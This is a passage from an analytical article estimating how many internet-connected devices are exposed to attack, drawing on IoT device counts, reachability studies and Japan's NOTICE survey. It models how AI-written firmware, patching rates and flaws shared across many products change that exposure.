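By making code easier to produce, AI can raise the number of exposed devices even if code quality stays the same. Suppose AI makes as many mistakes per line as people do, but a company uses it to add features and ships 25% more code. If flaws occur independently, the chance of a flaw rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7^1.25, or about 36%, which adds roughly 18,000 exposed devices. The AI tool would have to make 20% fewer mistakes per line to cancel the effect of the extra code.

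Companies may also launch products they would not otherwise have made. These products have no human-written version to compare with, so their entire chance of having a flaw counts as added risk. Another million devices with AI-written firmware would add 21,000 exposed devices if the chance of a flaw is 35%. At 25%, they would add 15,000, which exactly cancels the benefit of the safer code in the example above. The increase would be smaller if some of the new products replaced old routers that no longer get updates.

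### How many connected devices there are

Three estimates for the end of 2025 agree closely. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the number of active devices at 21 billion. IoT Analytics (2026) gives 21.1 billion, and Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, gives 22.3 billion. Their forecasts differ more. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion by 2031, while Transforma Insights does not expect that many until about 2035.

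With 21 billion devices and the other illustrative inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 410 million exposed devices. That is more than a hundred times the combined size of the four botnets that the authorities acted against in March 2026. Criminals do not hijack every device they could, but 410 million is still almost certainly far too high, because many of the 21 billion devices cannot be contacted directly from the internet. About 80% use short-range links such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee, according to Transforma Insights. TahawulTech's *Research predicts continued growth in IoT device use* puts Bluetooth's share alone at 24%. To exploit a serious flaw in a Bluetooth thermometer, an attacker generally has to be nearby or take over the phone or hub it connects to.

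The average connected device probably lasts less than ten years. Companies sold five billion in 2025, according to Transforma Insights. If there are 21 billion in total, they last roughly four to six years on average, depending on how fast sales have been growing. Ten years is still a reasonable estimate for many routers and electricity meters.

A global total is therefore a poor starting point. The formula works better when applied to one kind of device at a time, such as home routers in one country, with a reachable share measured for that group.

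### How many of them an attacker can reach

*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used data from the antivirus company Avast on 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes whose owners had scanned their own networks in December 2018. About 3% of the homes were visible from outside. Of the routers, 3.4% had a web page that anyone on the internet could reach, and under 1% offered Telnet logins. The homes all had a Windows computer with Avast's software, so they may not be typical, and the figures are now eight years old.

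The study also shows that the formula will probably underestimate exposure if it uses averages for all devices. Of the routers that outsiders could reach, 51.2% had a known vulnerability or weak password, compared with 25.8% of the others. Multiplying the 3.4% of routers that were reachable by the average for all routers, about 27%, gives 0.9% that are both reachable and weak. The real share was about 1.7%, nearly twice as high. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore measure the unpatched share and flaw chance among reachable devices.

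Home routers block most connections from outside, partly as a side effect of address sharing. The older internet protocol, IPv4, has too few addresses for every device, so the devices in a home share one, and the router drops incoming traffic that none of them requested. The newer protocol, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device to have its own, so a router blocks outside connections only if it has a firewall and the firewall is on.

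In *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) measured the effect of this change. Of the 93.8 million home IPv6 addresses that responded to them, about 7%, or 6.3 million, also answered on at least one of 30 network services, including several that botnets commonly attack. The share that answered was 4.7% for routers' outward-facing addresses and 18.7% for addresses inside the home.

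The researchers found 45,129 HP printers inside, 11 times as many as they could find through a search engine that covers all of IPv4. They also found cameras from the Chinese maker Dahua at 4,659 addresses, mostly in Brazil, and 802 smart lighting systems. More than 10,000 inside addresses ran versions of the remote login service SSH with known serious flaws, and 8,417 of those ran the same 2012 release of one SSH program.

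The 6.3 million is a minimum, because the researchers checked only a small part of the address space and skipped any address that did not respond to a first test message. The percentages are harder to interpret, because leaving out silent devices probably makes them too high as a share of all devices in homes, and many of the inside addresses seem to belong to the router itself. When Rye and colleagues compared the network distance to inside and outside addresses in the same home, 65% of the pairs appeared to be on one device. A service that responds is also not necessarily vulnerable. Rye and colleagues knew of no botnet of household devices that spreads over IPv6, so criminals may not be using this access yet.

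*Unconsidered Installations* (2024) points out that earlier studies of reachable devices concentrated on IPv4, and that the large scanning services list only a few such devices on IPv6. The share of devices those studies found reachable could therefore be too low for homes whose provider has since turned on IPv6.

The share of devices that can be reached depends on the attacker. Kimwolf's operators reached TV boxes through proxies already inside the home, so they could reach a larger share than any scan from outside would detect.

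### A check against Japan's monthly survey

Japan's communications ministry, a national research institute and the country's internet providers run a project called NOTICE that looks for vulnerable devices and has providers warn the owners. *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (衛藤, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the project observed 125 million addresses and found 14,667 devices with easily guessed passwords and 4,119 with high-risk firmware flaws.

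That is about 33 firmware flaws per million addresses. The worked example has 19,500 exposed devices per million, about 600 times as many.

Part of the gap comes from the way NOTICE counts. It identifies a product from information the device discloses, then looks the product up in a list of known flaws. It therefore misses products it cannot identify and flaws that are not on the list, like many of those that Tay and colleagues found. Many of the 125 million addresses may also have no device that responds. These reasons probably do not explain a factor of 600, so some of the illustrative inputs must be much too high for Japan, most likely the reachable share. Japan may also be safer than average, since two-thirds of the reachable routers in the study by Kumar and colleagues were in Central America, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

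Forescout, a security company, counts 22 million "internet-exposed devices" in Japan, over a thousand times as many as NOTICE's two categories combined. Both figures can be right, because a device can be visible on the internet without having a known flaw or a weak password. Readers can learn little from a headline about exposed devices unless they know which of these the author counted.

Counts of exposed devices also don't measure how much harm each one could cause. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) finds about 134,000 industrial control systems reachable by anyone on the internet. That is far fewer than the millions of home devices, but an attack on one of these systems could stop a pump or a production line. About 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, where researchers often cannot identify the owners to warn them.

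### Which inputs change the answer most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore matter most. Each row below changes one input of the worked example.

| Change | Exposed devices | AI's added effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 195,000 | +15,000 |
| Reachable share 3.4% | 66,300 | +5,100 |
| Reachable share 18.7% | 364,650 | +28,050 |
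| Unpatched share 30% | 97,500 | +7,500 |
| 90% of devices have AI-written code | 207,000 | +27,000 |
| AI flaw chance 25% | 165,000 | −15,000 |
| AI flaw chance 45% | 225,000 | +45,000 |

The reachable share is the most uncertain input to the total. Measurements range from a few percent to nearly a fifth, and the Japanese survey suggests an even lower figure. The unpatched share is the next most uncertain. Researchers know it for some individual flaws, but nobody has an average for all devices.

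The difference between the chance of a flaw in AI-written firmware and in human-written firmware matters most to the estimate of AI's added effect, because it alone determines whether AI raises or lowers the number of exposed devices. It also has the least evidence of any input. The five-percentage-point difference in the example is a guess, since no study has compared AI-written and human-written versions of the same shipped firmware. The share of devices with AI-written code is also a guess, because the adoption surveys did not measure it.

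Exposure can be reduced without better evidence about AI. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (高嶋, 2026) describes two successes from the NOTICE project. In one, an internet provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to a D-Link router built into the walls, and the number of vulnerable routers that NOTICE could detect fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The routers were still vulnerable, but most attackers could no longer reach them. In the other, a Japanese manufacturer sent out a fix for its home router while NOTICE issued warnings, and the number of hosts spreading malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000.

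Warnings on their own are less dependable. When 高嶋 and colleagues tested how people react to NOTICE's emails, only 5% of participants recognized that the warning concerned them. Many of the others had seen it but took it for spam or thought it didn't apply to them.

### Exposure over ten years

The worked example estimates exposure at a single moment. A flaw does more damage if it stays open for years, so it is also useful to count exposed years, the years a vulnerable, reachable device spends without a fix. A vulnerable, reachable device that lasts ten years and never gets a fix has ten exposed years.

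Now suppose a fix is available from the start, and every two years half of the remaining devices receive it. The share still unpatched after *t* years is 2^(−t/2). Adding this up over ten years gives

(2 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁵) ≈ 2.8 exposed years per device.

This assumes that updates arrive steadily and continue for the whole ten years. Other assumptions, also illustrative, give higher figures:

| Situation | Exposed years per device |
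|---|---|
| Half of the remaining devices patched every two years | 2.8 |
| The same, but patching stops after five years | 3.3 |
| The same, but a fifth of devices never get the fix | 4.2 |
| The same, but patching stops after two years | 5.4 |
| No patching | 10 |

The row with a fifth of devices left over is probably closer to reality than the smooth curve. 衛藤 reports that the number of vulnerable devices falls clearly after NOTICE sends warnings, but that the decline later levels off and leaves a persistent remainder. For example, after the apartment provider blocked access to its wall-mounted routers, NOTICE detected 1,295 of them in June 2024 and still found 1,291 in August.

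In the worked example, AI-written code leaves 25,000 more reachable devices with a serious flaw before any patching. If none of them is ever patched, that adds 250,000 exposed years. If half of the remaining flawed devices are patched every two years, it adds about 70,000. Patching at that rate therefore reduces the effect of AI-written code on exposure by more than two-thirds, whether that code is worse or safer.

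### How shared flaws change the worst case

Up to this point the calculation has produced averages, and shared flaws can leave an average unchanged while making a disaster far more likely. Take 100 products, each with 6,000 reachable units that would not get a fix, or 600,000 units in all. Suppose each product has a 5% chance of a particular serious flaw. The expected number of exposed devices is

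100 × 6,000 × 0.05 = 30,000.

If the products' flaws are independent, about five of the 100 will have one. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically lies from the average, is

6,000 × √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 13,000.

More than 100,000 exposed devices would be extremely unlikely, with a chance of about one in 100,000.

If all 100 products instead have the same code, or code from a model that makes the same mistake every time, they are either all safe or all vulnerable. The average number of exposed devices is still 30,000, but there is now a 5% chance of 600,000, about as many as Mirai had infected at its peak.

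AI tools repeat errors, but not every time, so the truth probably lies between these extremes. The middle row below assumes a 1% chance that all the products share the flaw, and keeps each product's total chance of having the flaw at 5%.

| Assumption | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of no exposed devices | Chance of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 30,000 | 13,000 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
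| 1% chance of a common flaw | 30,000 | 58,000 | 1.6% | 1% |
| One flaw common to all | 30,000 | 131,000 | 95% | 5% |

Even a small chance of a common flaw makes the outcome much less predictable. A very large attack can overwhelm a network that would have withstood ten smaller ones, so harm can grow faster than the number of devices, and the average is not enough to judge the risk. A regulator or internet provider should therefore worry more about the last row than the first.

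The real market is more concentrated than the example's 100 equal products. Kumar and colleagues found devices from about 14,300 companies, but 100 of those companies made 90% of the devices. If one product in the example accounted for half of the 600,000 units, the standard deviation would be about 66,000, even if flaws were independent across products. AI-written code would add to the risk that popular products and widely used SDKs already create.

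Concentration can also make repairs faster. In March 2022 NOTICE found more than 4,000 apparently identical devices with a password problem on one Japanese provider's network. They were routers from a single manufacturer that the provider had given its customers. The provider got corrected firmware from the manufacturer and had finished installing it by early May.
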